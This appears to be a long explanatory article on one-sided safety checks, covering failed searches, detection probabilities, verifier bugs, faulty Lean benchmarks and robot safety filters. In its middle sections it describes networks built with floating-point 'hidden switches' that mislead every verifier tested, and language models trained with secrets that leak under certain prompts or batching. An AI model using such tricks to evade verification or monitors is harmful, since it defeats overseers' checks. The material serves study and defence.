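# One-sided safety checks: interpreting failed searches, limiting false alarms and setting search budgets

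## What a one-sided safety check can and cannot show

A one-sided safety check is a test in which one result is proof and the other means only that a search found nothing. Engineers run such checks on robots, programs, neural networks and language models, mostly because finding one example is much easier than ruling out every example. For instance, a single collision-free path shows that a robot can stop safely, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out every path it could take.

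Suppose a robot is moving among obstacles and its controller proposes a move. Before the robot makes it, a safety filter (a component that replaces moves it cannot certify) searches for a way to brake to a stop afterwards without hitting anything. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that searches by sampling. The filter predicts where the move would leave the robot and simulates several hundred sampled control sequences from there. If any sequence stays clear of the obstacles, the robot makes the move and the filter stores that sequence as a backup. If every sequence fails, the robot follows the backup from the previous step.

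A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it generated inputs, often millions of them, and recording any that cause a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) points out that an input that exposes a vulnerability shows that one exists, but running the fuzzer for a week or even a year without finding such an input does not show that the program has none.

Both searches look for a witness, an object that proves a claim once someone has checked it. The braking path is a safety witness because it proves the move safe, and the crashing input is a violation witness because it proves the program faulty. A check is sound if it never issues a false proof, given its stated model and specification. The filter is sound if every path it accepts avoids the obstacles in its model of the room, even if that model is inaccurate. A search is complete if it always finds a witness when one exists. Neither of these searches is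 complete. Each has a search budget, here a number of samples or hours, and if it runs out before a witness is found, the verdict should be "unresolved".

Somebody still has to act on an unresolved case, and that is where the errors collect. The filter treats an unresolved move as unsafe, so its typical error is the false alarm, a safe item that the check fails to pass. A software team that ships after a clean fuzzing run treats unresolved as safe and risks a missed violation, an unsafe item that the check passes. (Papers on training with verifiers call these a false negative and a false positive.)

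In Park and colleagues' tests, a learned controller drove five simulated vehicles through a crossing without traffic lights and caused a collision in 15 of 100 cases. Adding the filter prevented all the collisions, but it intervened in 38 cases, 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway. In those 23 cases, the controller was about to drive a safe continuation that the filter's sampling search had failed to find.

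### Two directions of search

The two searches look for opposite outcomes, but both try to prove that something exists, either a path that stops safely or an input that crashes the program. Logicians call such a claim Σ₁ if a mechanical check can settle each candidate, and they call its denial, a claim about every candidate, Π₁. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies this distinction to searches with a limited budget. Such a search answers "yes" only when it has found a witness, meaning a candidate that passes the check, so only its "no" can be wrong. If no algorithm can decide the underlying question, as none can for whether an arbitrary program ever misbehaves, the search wrongly answers "no" in infinitely many cases, however good its method of proposing candidates. A better method finds more witnesses within the budget, but a failed search still doesn't prove that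 there are none.

That theorem covers all programs at once. It gives no error rate for the few that people want to check, and it doesn't stop anyone from proving a particular program safe. The usual proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, remains true after every step the program can take, and rules out the crash. The search for such a proof may also fail. Running both a prover and a fuzzer on a program can give three verdicts (proven safe, proven unsafe or unresolved), while either tool alone can give only two of them.

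Motion planners, proof searches and bound-based network verifiers look for safety witnesses. Bound-based verifiers compute outer limits on a neural network's output over a whole range of inputs. Fuzzers, red teams and falsifiers look for violation witnesses. Red teams are people or programs that attack a system to bring out harmful behaviour, and falsifiers search simulated runs of a controller for one that breaks its specification.

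| Tool | What it seeks | What a find proves | What a failure leaves open | Usual mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion planner | A collision-free path | The move is safe in the robot's model | Whether the samples missed a path | Calling the rejected move dangerous |
| Proof search | A proof that the program meets its specification | No input breaks the specification | Whether the program is faulty or the proof is just hard to find | Reading "not proved" as "false" |
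| Bound-based network verifier | Output limits that stay inside the safe range | Every input in the range gives a safe output | Whether the network is unsafe or the limits are too loose | Counting unverified inputs as unsafe |
| Fuzzer | A crashing input | The program has a bug | All the inputs it never tried | Calling the program bug-free |
| Red team | An attack that brings out harmful behaviour | The system can behave that way | Attacks nobody tried | Taking "we found nothing" for "it is safe" |
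| Falsifier | A simulated run that breaks the specification | The controller fails in the simulator | Situations the search never reached | Treating the search as verification |
| Automated monitor | Signs of trouble, with no witness | Nothing by itself | Whether the flag or the pass is right | Treating either answer as proof |

Running a search longer does not always resolve an unresolved case. Many sampling planners are probabilistically complete, which *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) defines as finding a path, if one exists, when time goes to infinity. Every real run stops sooner, and if no path exists, the planner can keep sampling until someone stops it. In low-dimensional problems, some methods can prove that no path exists by building a closed hull around the start or the goal. A planner that accepts only paths meeting a conservative safety condition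 may also report "no solution" when a collision-free path exists, as *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) warns. More samples will not help if the condition excludes every such path.

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) built a simplified graph of a learned controller's behaviour from recorded runs and checked it for unsafe sequences. Finding none did not show that the controller was safe, because the recordings might lack the transitions that would reveal a violation. They therefore also searched simulated runs, starting from the states that looked riskiest.

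Automated monitors often sit in the same place in a system as one-sided checks, but they work differently. A typical monitor is a classifier or a language model that reads an action or an argument and gives a verdict, with no witness for either answer. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model in this role may reject a good argument or miss a flaw in a bad one when the subject is near the limit of its competence. Its false-alarm rate and its miss rate both have to be measured.

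A learned checker that must never pass anything bad can make many more mistakes while learning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to learn to check chains of reasoning when the right checker is one of a finite set of candidates. A learner that may err in both directions can follow the majority of the candidates, and its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of their number. For some sets, a learner that may never pass a bad argument can make nearly as many mistakes as there are candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that is about ten mistakes for the first learner and 999 for the second.

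### Proof and evidence

Failing to find a witness can be evidence that none exists, although people who run these checks often say it proves nothing. They are right that it isn't proof, with one exception.

The classic statement of what testing can show comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote that tests can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". The line appears in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, and in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). *Notes on Structured Programming* gives the example of a machine at Dijkstra's university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years, so anyone testing the circuit from outside could try only a negligible share of the multiplications it had to get right. The argument assumes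 that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the program's structure instead.

A failed search can rule out failures when the set is small enough to search completely. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) searched a fixed set of 4,096 prompts completely. They trained made-up secrets into language models, trained the models to refuse to reveal them, and tested each of 48 secret-model pairs on every prompt. A pair was UNSAFE if any prompt made the model reveal the secret, SAFE if a complete and valid record showed no leak, and UNKNOWN otherwise. Thirty pairs were UNSAFE and 18 were SAFE.

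Even those 18 proofs apply only to specific prompts and a specific batch size. One SAFE pairing leaked its secret when the same prompts ran in batches of eight instead of one at a time, and it also leaked in a separate search that used other prompts.

Some hold that a clean run provides no evidence of safety unless the search is exhaustive. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor for the view that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, the result supports no degree of confidence that the program is free of them. Kang and Kim's notion of assurance also has no degrees, since a statement either has a proof or does not.

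Some failed searches are very convincing evidence. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a large number is prime, looks for witnesses that the number is composite. For any odd composite number above a trivial size, at least three quarters of the possible choices are witnesses, so the probability that twenty random choices all miss is below one in a trillion. Cryptographic software relies on this test. Computer scientists call its error one-sided because it can accept a composite number but never rejects a prime. *iSMC* (2026), a program that checks system designs against specifications, also has one-sided error. It certifies its results through an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover with probability 1, and it accepts a false claim with at most a small probability that the designers can calculate in advance. Fuzzers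 have no comparable bound on the probability of missing a bug.

What makes these methods convincing is a known detection probability, d, the chance that the search finds a witness if one exists. Let p be the probability, before the search, that there is a witness. The search can come back empty in two ways. Either a witness exists and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or none exists, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd. After an empty search, then, the probability that a witness exists is

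p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The formula assumes that the search never reports a witness that is not there. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, a failed search lowers the probability that a witness exists to 0.09. With d = 0.1, the probability only falls to 0.47, so the failed search is weak evidence. Teams that look for sunken ships use the same arithmetic, with a lower d in deep water. Unless p is already 0 or 1, a failed search leaves the probability unchanged only if d is zero. With fuzzers, however, nobody knows d at the start.

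The starting probability matters just as much, particularly for the robot. Suppose that 99% of the moves its controller proposes have a safe braking path, and that the filter finds such a path nine times in ten when one exists. After a failed search, the probability that a safe path exists is still 0.91, so about ten in eleven interventions are false alarms. Raising d to 0.99 reduces that share only to one in two. In a fuzzing run, the same 0.91 would mean that a bug very probably remains.

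Feng and Stiller's complete records make it possible to calculate d rather than guess it. An audit of 256 prompts chosen at random from the 4,096 would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking pairings, so d is 0.59 on average. Since 30 of the 48 pairings leak, p is 0.63, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a leak from 0.63 to 0.41. That is a real reduction, but the remaining probability is too high to rely on a clean audit.

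The spread around the average is also wide. Thirteen pairings, each with at most seven leaking prompts, together account for 10.5 of the 12.3 expected misses. Where only one prompt leaks, d is 256/4,096, or about 6%, and an auditor would have to run 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. Any value of d therefore depends on the kind of witness assumed, and planners, fuzzers and red teams each need their own way of estimating it.

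### The rule of three

Without a value for d, a tester can often still bound how often the bad event occurs. Suppose each trial has the same probability r of a crash. Then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n trials produce no crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n. For a thousand trials, that bound is about 0.3%.

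The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited it to Hanley, recommended it for n above 30, and asked surgeons to remember it when a report lists no complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains that the same approach works for other confidence levels; for 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6. If an auditor draws 256 prompts from 4,096 and all are clean, the rule allows up to 48 leaking prompts among the 4,096. Feng and Stiller's exact figure is 46, which is lower because their auditor never draws the same prompt twice.

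Safety searches often break the assumptions behind the bound. The trials have to be independent and share one event rate, but many fuzzers choose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones. The trials also have to resemble actual use, so a bound from random inputs doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst input. And the tester has to notice every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any "zero events" claim how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed and for how long.

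Even when the bound is valid, a rate below 3/n need not be zero. After a million inputs without a crash, the crash rate could still be up to three per million, or thirty crashes a day for a service that handles ten million similar inputs daily. *Missing data as data* uses the rule to assess when absence of evidence counts as evidence of absence, and reports that the interval shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but that the case for true absence becomes strong only when the sample is close to the whole population.

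The bound can also mislead when used as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% bounds may lead to poor decisions later, and recommends including existing knowledge in the prior probability. Suppose a team has tested one component 100 times and another 10,000 times, with no failures in either. If the team ranks them by upper bound, the first component looks a hundred times as risky only because it has been tested less. If earlier versions of the second component failed often, the team should take that into account too.

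## Checking that a found witness is valid

A witness proves at most a claim about a model, and sometimes not even that. A real robot may have weaker brakes than the simulated one, the specification may leave out a hazard, and the program that accepted the braking path may have a bug. Four checks cover these possibilities, and they work best in this order:

1. Restate the claim in full, including which version of the system it covers, for how long, and what counts as a failure.
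2. List everything the claim assumes about the system and its surroundings.
3. Recheck the witness with a small program that shares no code with the search.
4. Test the assumptions against the real system.

The recheck usually takes little computation. Park and colleagues' filter may need hundreds of simulations to find a safe path, but rechecking that path takes only one. The checking program can be slow, simple and short enough for someone to read in full. But it can't replace the other checks, because a second program that uses the same model will accept the same wrong path.

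Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, proved that a learned controller docks one spacecraft with another without breaking a speed limit that drops as they get closer. Their safety witness is a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is at most 1 in every permitted starting state and at least 1.00001 in every unsafe state, and it falls by at least 0.0000001 at each time step until the craft docks. A craft that starts in a permitted state therefore never reaches an unsafe one.

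The proof assumes that a linear approximation describes the orbital motion, that the craft weighs exactly 12 kg, that the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force and that nothing else disturbs the craft. It covers each time step but not the motion in between. The margins are also tiny. A drop of 0.0000001 is about the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in single-precision arithmetic, so a rounding error or a slightly heavier craft could cancel it.

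Some approximations do no harm because they make the claim harder to prove. Mandal and colleagues replaced a circular docking zone of radius 0.5 m with a square of side 0.7 m that fits inside it, so any craft that reaches the square has also reached the circle.

### Gaps between the model and the robot

Many planners test a path for collisions only at points along it, so the robot can clip something between two tests. Simple geometry gives the largest overlap that such a test can miss. Take a round robot of radius r that moves in a straight line, with a test every s metres. The worst obstacle is a thin pole or a sharp corner that just touches the robot's edge at two consecutive tests. It reaches furthest into the robot halfway between them. At that moment the pole, the robot's centre and the centre's position at either test form a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse r and one side s/2.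 The overlap is therefore

h = r − √(r² − s²/4),

or about s²/(8r) when the steps are short.

A robot with a radius of 30 cm that moves at 2 m/s, with a test every 0.1 seconds, covers a distance s of 20 cm between tests. The tests can miss an overlap of up to 1.7 cm. With a test every 0.2 seconds, that rises to 7.6 cm. At 0.3 seconds, the robot moves its full width between tests, and a pole can pass right through its centre undetected. If the obstacle moves too, s is the distance the robot covers relative to it.

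One remedy is to test a slightly larger robot, with radius √(r² + s²/4). In the first case, the radius grows from 30 cm to 31.6 cm, which causes some false alarms on paths that pass within 1.6 cm of an obstacle. Another remedy is to check the whole area that the robot sweeps between two time steps. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) do this in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* by joining the robot's two predicted positions with a straight line. The real path may curve, but it strays from the line by at most a(Δt)²/8, where a is the acceleration limit and Δt is the time step, so they add that distance to the robot's radius. For a limit of 4 m/s² and a step of 0.1 seconds, the added distance is 5 mm.

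Finer collision tests don't help if the model overestimates how hard the robot can brake. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 60 cm away and, in its model, it can always slow down by at least 3.5 m/s². Under that assumption it needs at most 57 cm to stop, so the braking path is a valid witness. On a wet patch, the robot manages only 3 m/s². It would need 67 cm to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. An independent checker would also have accepted the path, because it would have used the same value of 3.5 m/s².

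Only measurements on the real floor can test the braking figure of 3.5 m/s². If 300 emergency stops all reach it, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of stops are weaker, provided that the test floors resemble the ones where the robot will work.

Thumm and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. It covers every disturbance inside a stated set but none outside it, and they note that their equations only approximate the robot's motion. In one set of simulations, they also gave the filter the exact position of every obstacle, because the simulated lidar could not see behind objects and allowing for hidden obstacles would have made the filter more restrictive. A robot that relies on its own lidar doesn't have that information.

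The specification can fail even when the physics is right. The same filter needs every backup path to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, which for most robots means standing still. In one simulated task, the robot had to drive to the correct button among several, and touching any other button counted as a violation. But the correct button could become a wrong one as soon as the robot touched it. A robot that had stopped against the button would then be in violation without moving, so ending a backup path in a stop did not guarantee that the robot would avoid button violations.

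Thumm and colleagues noticed this and left the buttons out of the filter's guarantee. In their tests, the filtered robots still pressed wrong buttons but hit no fixed or moving obstacles. Restating the claim is the check that finds this kind of gap, because whoever restates it has to ask whether a stopped robot is safe in that task.

### Bugs and rounding errors in verifiers

A program that implements a sound verification method can still be unsound. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers is a good example, partly because it checks the two possible answers differently. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool that reports that a property holds supplies no proof. If tools disagree, the organisers accept the violation only if the counterexample is valid.

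Rerunning a counterexample takes care. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. If a property held inside the stated range but failed just outside it, two contradictory answers could both be correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the range. The organisers ignored the tool's reported output and recomputed it with a fixed version of the software. If the recomputed output broke the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had reported that the property held.

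Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early work in progress, accounted for 955 of these cases, NeuralSAT for 94 and nnenum for 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case and solved 3,164 instances. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they overstate the number of false proofs caught. But a false proof is usually discovered only if someone finds the counterexample, so some may have gone unnoticed.

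In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in 26 small networks by training them to give wrong answers on chosen inputs and right answers nearby. They kept the 206 cases in which strong automated attacks failed to find the planted counterexample. Any verifier that certifies one of these cases has a bug, and the benchmark revealed such bugs in three well-established verifiers.

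Two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small windows of an image, had ten planted cases between them. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two search modes, certified all ten. Both tools relied on the same library, which, until its developers fixed the bug, wrongly treated each pooling window as starting where the previous one ended. One tool's answer therefore could not confirm the other's, and for the same reason the recheck should share no code with the search.

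The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly certified 19 of 20 cases with planted counterexamples on vision transformers, a type of image network. Its developers suspect the link to an outside solver, but nobody has confirmed the cause. In that year's competition, Marabou had claimed to verify every instance in a vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, and the claim was only later found to be unsound.

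Rounding can mislead even a verifier with no ordinary bugs. In single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding. It gives 1 if the computer subtracts 100,000,000 from itself before adding the 1. A network can use such a sum as a hidden switch that is off in the verifier and on in the deployed system. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

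These were deliberate attacks, so they give little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident. They matter most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already described this risk. It recommends that verifiers model the rounding of the deployed network, or that developers use quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

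### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, the small program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement, but the kernel cannot check whether that statement says what its author meant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the checkers used to train language models, cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that lists 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven.

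*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) used automated checkers to audit 13 released versions of the benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in all. Many of the checkers look for a risky expression, such as a division, and try to prove that the statement rules the risk out, for instance by requiring a non-zero divisor. If a checker can't prove this, it reports a finding. These expressions are risky because Lean defines division by zero as zero, and 2 − 3 as zero for natural numbers, so a careless translation can change a problem's meaning without causing an error.

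Most of the 4,833 findings are therefore failed searches for a guard, and some are false alarms. On the ProverBench benchmark, a language model reviewed the warnings and cut them from 427 to 277. The 398 proven findings have machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of them, 199, are uses of axioms in ProverBench. These axioms let a prover assume what it should prove. Several of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of the same benchmark, so dividing 4,833 or 398 by 10,318 does not give a defect rate.

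Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults and tried two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Other faults make a problem too easy. One benchmark statement had contradictory hypotheses, from which a prover can derive anything. The AI system Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed that the statement was mistranslated until the trivial proof appeared.

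Before relying on a formal proof, it is worth trying to prove the statement's negation and to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. Success at either shows that the statement is flawed, but failure at both doesn't show that it is correct, so someone who knows the subject still has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. Language models can help choose which statements to read first. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

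The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the apply? command report success without a proof that had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and its community has released a separate program, comparator, that checks finished proofs against a short list of permitted axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict checks like this but note that comparator does not address bugs like the apply? bug.

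### Crashes and harmful outputs

Violation witnesses need the same checks. Rechecking a crash means running the same input on a fresh copy of the program, and sometimes the crash does not recur. It may have depended on timing or on memory left over from earlier inputs, or the test set-up may have called the program in a way that no user could. But a clean replay is itself a failed search, and ten in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash that recurs in up to 26% of runs. The crash is unresolved until someone reproduces or explains it. Saving the exact input, the program version, the random seed and the preceding inputs makes it easier to do either.

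Searches on learned controllers can log violations that never happened. The falsifier that Le and colleagues built records a violation whenever a learned risk score passes a threshold, so each record is a prediction of failure. The search also alters states to create unfamiliar situations, some of which the controller might never reach. Before counting such a record as a witness, a tester has to show that the controller can reach the state, run it from there and watch it fail.

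Le and colleagues treat an unsafe path in their graph of the controller's behaviour as certain proof that the controller is unsafe, but each point in the graph stands for a cluster of similar states. One recorded run may lead into a cluster and a different run may lead out of it towards danger, while no single run does both. Replaying the path in the simulator would show whether the controller actually follows it to an unsafe state.

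Checking a witness from a language model starts with deciding what it is meant to prove. An authentic transcript proves that the model can produce a certain text, even if the text never appears again. A claim about how often the text appears needs repeated runs. Whether the text is harmful is a separate judgement. A reply may look like instructions for making a poison but be useless in practice, or it may quote a dangerous request while refusing it. A grader that only looks for compliance could mark both as harmful, and an expert has to judge whether instructions would work.

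Adding more automated graders may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, amounted to only about two independent votes because their errors were correlated. Even a fairly accurate grader can produce mostly false witnesses when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that a grader flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 harmful outputs and about 200 harmless ones, so a red team that reported every flagged output as a violation would be wrong more than 90% of the time.

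## Searching for a safe fallback and interpreting a failed search

A robot can stay safe even if its search for a braking path often fails, provided that it never makes a move without a checked way to stop afterwards. A safety filter that relies on this idea repeats the same procedure at every time step:

1. The controller proposes an action for the next step, such as a tenth of a second of driving.
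2. The filter adds a manoeuvre that starts where the action ends and finishes in a safe state, such as standing still outside the path of other traffic.
3. It calculates every position that the obstacles could reach before the robot gets to the safe state.
4. It checks that the action and the manoeuvre together avoid all of those positions.
5. If they do, the robot executes the action, and the filter stores the manoeuvre as the new fallback.
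6. If they don't, the filter may try other actions and manoeuvres. If nothing passes in time, the robot follows the fallback from the previous step.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) applied this procedure to a simulated car at road junctions. The car aims for 9 m/s and replans every 0.1 seconds. Its fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so stopping takes up to 2.25 seconds. If the planner's first choice of acceleration fails the check, the planner shifts it gradually towards braking until a plan passes. In the worst case, the planner uses the stored fallback.

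Gentler braking makes the check fail more often. On one of the simulated roads, the filter allows for other cars travelling at up to 15.4 m/s, which is 10% over the limit. Such a car covers 35 m in the 2.25 seconds needed to stop, and the filter has to keep clear of that whole stretch. Braking at 2 m/s² would increase the stopping time to 4.5 seconds and the distance to 69 m, so the filter would reject many more safe moves. Braking at 8 m/s², about the most that dry asphalt allows, would cut the distance to 17 m but make every intervention an emergency stop.

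### Why an incomplete search is enough

The procedure's safety proof uses induction over time steps to show that the robot has a certified fallback from its current state at the start of every step.

The robot begins in a safe state with a certified fallback, so the claim holds at the first step. Suppose it holds at step k. If the search succeeds, the robot executes an action that has passed the check, and its fallback at step k + 1 is the manoeuvre that the filter added to that action. If the search fails, the robot follows the first part of its stored fallback, and the rest is still valid at step k + 1. If the robot has reached the end of its stored fallback, it is in a safe state and stays there. In each case the robot avoids every obstacle during step k and has a certified fallback at step k + 1.

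This argument does not require the search to find a fallback whenever one exists. If the search failed every time, the robot would follow its first fallback and then stand still forever, which is safe but useless. An incomplete search therefore causes false alarms rather than collisions, which can happen if the check is unsound.

The induction does make five assumptions:

- The robot starts with a certified fallback. If someone switches the filter on when the robot is already speeding towards a wall, there may be none.
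- The predicted positions include every position that an obstacle actually reaches, even if the robot has not seen the obstacle yet.
- The robot follows the path that passed the check, within whatever tracking error the check allows for.
- The final state stays safe indefinitely.
- The filter reaches a verdict before the robot has to act.

The last assumption is easy to satisfy, because the filter can count running out of time as a failed search. Whether the fourth holds depends on the situation. Orzechowski and colleagues treat a full stop as safe in urban areas only if the car is not merging into or crossing another lane. A car that stops halfway across a junction blocks other traffic, so its fallback must be to stop before the junction or continue through a large enough gap.

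### Model predictive shielding

A filter can also rely on a backup controller that always acts the same way in the same state, instead of storing a path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed this approach for robots with learned controllers. Its filter, called a shield, simulates one step of the learned controller and then up to N steps of the backup controller. If the simulated robot avoids unsafe states and reaches a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe forever, the learned controller acts. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

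The same induction applies to recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup controller can bring the robot safely to one of those permanently safe states within N steps. The learned controller acts only if its action leads to a recoverable state. If the backup controller acts instead, it moves the robot one step along a route that ends safely, so the next state is also recoverable. Bastani adds that the check can safely return "no" if it runs out of time.

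The backup controller has two parts. In a walking robot, a recovery controller brings the robot from a run to a standstill, and an equilibrium controller keeps it upright there. The recovery controller can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the shield simulates each recovery before the robot depends on it. Only the equilibrium controller needs a proof in advance, and only for a small region around the standstill. Proving in advance that a controller is safe from every state can take time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

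Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that must move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The learned controllers had trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs of that length, the learned controller was safe without the shield, which only reduced the distance the cart travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the share of safe states fell almost to zero without the shield and stayed at 100% with it. A version of the shield without the recovery controller was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because the shield rejected every action that left the region around the standstill.

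These guarantees assume that the robot's motion is deterministic and modeled exactly. To prove that the cart's equilibrium controller works, Bastani replaced the true equations with polynomials. Bastani acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not apply to the true equations, although the cart stayed safe in practice.

The shield also tries only one recovery at each step, whereas Park and colleagues' filter samples several hundred control sequences. A single simulation takes less compute, but if it fails, some other manoeuvre might have worked. The detection probability therefore depends on how good the recovery controller is, and a better controller reduces false alarms without changing the safety proof.

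### Obstacles that the robot cannot see

If a filter considers only the obstacles in view, the induction can fail. When a car comes out from behind a parked lorry, the stored fallback may lead into it, because the filter never checked the fallback against that car. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions between driverless Waymo vehicles and hidden road users. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a car and a delivery truck hid a cyclist, and in Phoenix an SUV hid a vehicle that was turning left. The collision reports do not assign blame.

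Orzechowski and colleagues account for hidden traffic by placing an imaginary vehicle on each edge of the car's field of view from which a vehicle could enter the car's path. The imaginary vehicle may be anywhere along the edge, moving at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit, in any direction within 22.5 degrees of the lane. The filter then calculates everywhere it could go. A vehicle that accelerates, brakes or swerves at up to *a* m/s² can be at most ½*at*² metres from where a constant velocity would have taken it after *t* seconds. They set *a* to 10, which gives 5 m after one second. Covering all the possible starting positions, speeds and directions makes the region larger, and accounting for the shape of the lane makes it smaller.

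In one test, a container hid one arm of a T-junction until the car was about 2 m from merging. Without imaginary vehicles, the car drove on at full speed for 2.1 seconds, saw another vehicle and braked too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With imaginary vehicles, it slowed down in advance and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, the car could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

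Slowing for an empty road is a false alarm, but more computation would not prevent it, because no certificate exists for the faster move given what the car can see. The car can get one only by seeing more or by using what it saw earlier. In another test, a passing vehicle blocked the view of a lane that had been partly visible a moment before. The car slowed more than necessary because the filter did not use the earlier view to narrow where a hidden vehicle could be.

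A planner can also take the filter into account before the filter intervenes. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s. Near the crest, the visible distance ahead drops from 50 m to 15 m. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. To be able to stop within 15 m, it has to slow to about 11 m/s.

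They compared three planners. One ignored hidden vehicles, kept up its speed and could not stop for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. Adding a safety filter prevented that collision, but the car made an emergency stop after two seconds of normal driving, whether or not anything was behind the crest. If the road was clear, it then accelerated hard until the filter intervened again.

The third planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles. It keeps a branch only if the branch avoids the traffic the planner expects and ends in a state with a fallback against everything that might be hidden. With this planner, the car slowed down gradually, could still stop in time and never needed the filter. Anyone reproducing the planner should follow the paper's pseudocode, because the formulas in the text give both conditions the wrong sign.

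The simulation had one lane and assumed that the car detects everything in its line of sight. The predicted positions also assume that hidden drivers obey certain rules. Orzechowski and colleagues similarly assume that hidden drivers stay within 110% of the speed limit, so their guarantee doesn't cover a driver at one and a half times the limit. Both filters protect the car against the worst behaviour within a stated set, so the car's operators have to decide whether that set is wide enough for the roads the car uses.

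### How random-sampling planners work

Braking usually leaves only a few manoeuvres to try, but a robot arm reaching into a crowded shelf needs a much larger search. The planner searches the configuration space, where each point describes one complete placement of the robot. For an arm with six joints, a point consists of six angles, so the space has six dimensions, or degrees of freedom. Obstacles block regions of this space. These regions are usually too complicated to describe exactly, but a collision checker can test any single configuration.

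Orthey and colleagues describe two main families of planners, one of which is roadmap planners. A roadmap planner draws random configurations, discards the blocked ones and tries to join each of the others to its nearest neighbours, usually by a straight line. It keeps the collision-free connections, and any chain of them from the start to the goal is a path. The planner can reuse the roadmap for other starts and goals.

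A tree planner grows a tree outwards from the start. It draws a random configuration, finds the nearest point already in the tree and takes a short step from there towards the random configuration. If the step is collision-free, it becomes a new branch. Many planners also grow a second tree from the goal and try to join the two.

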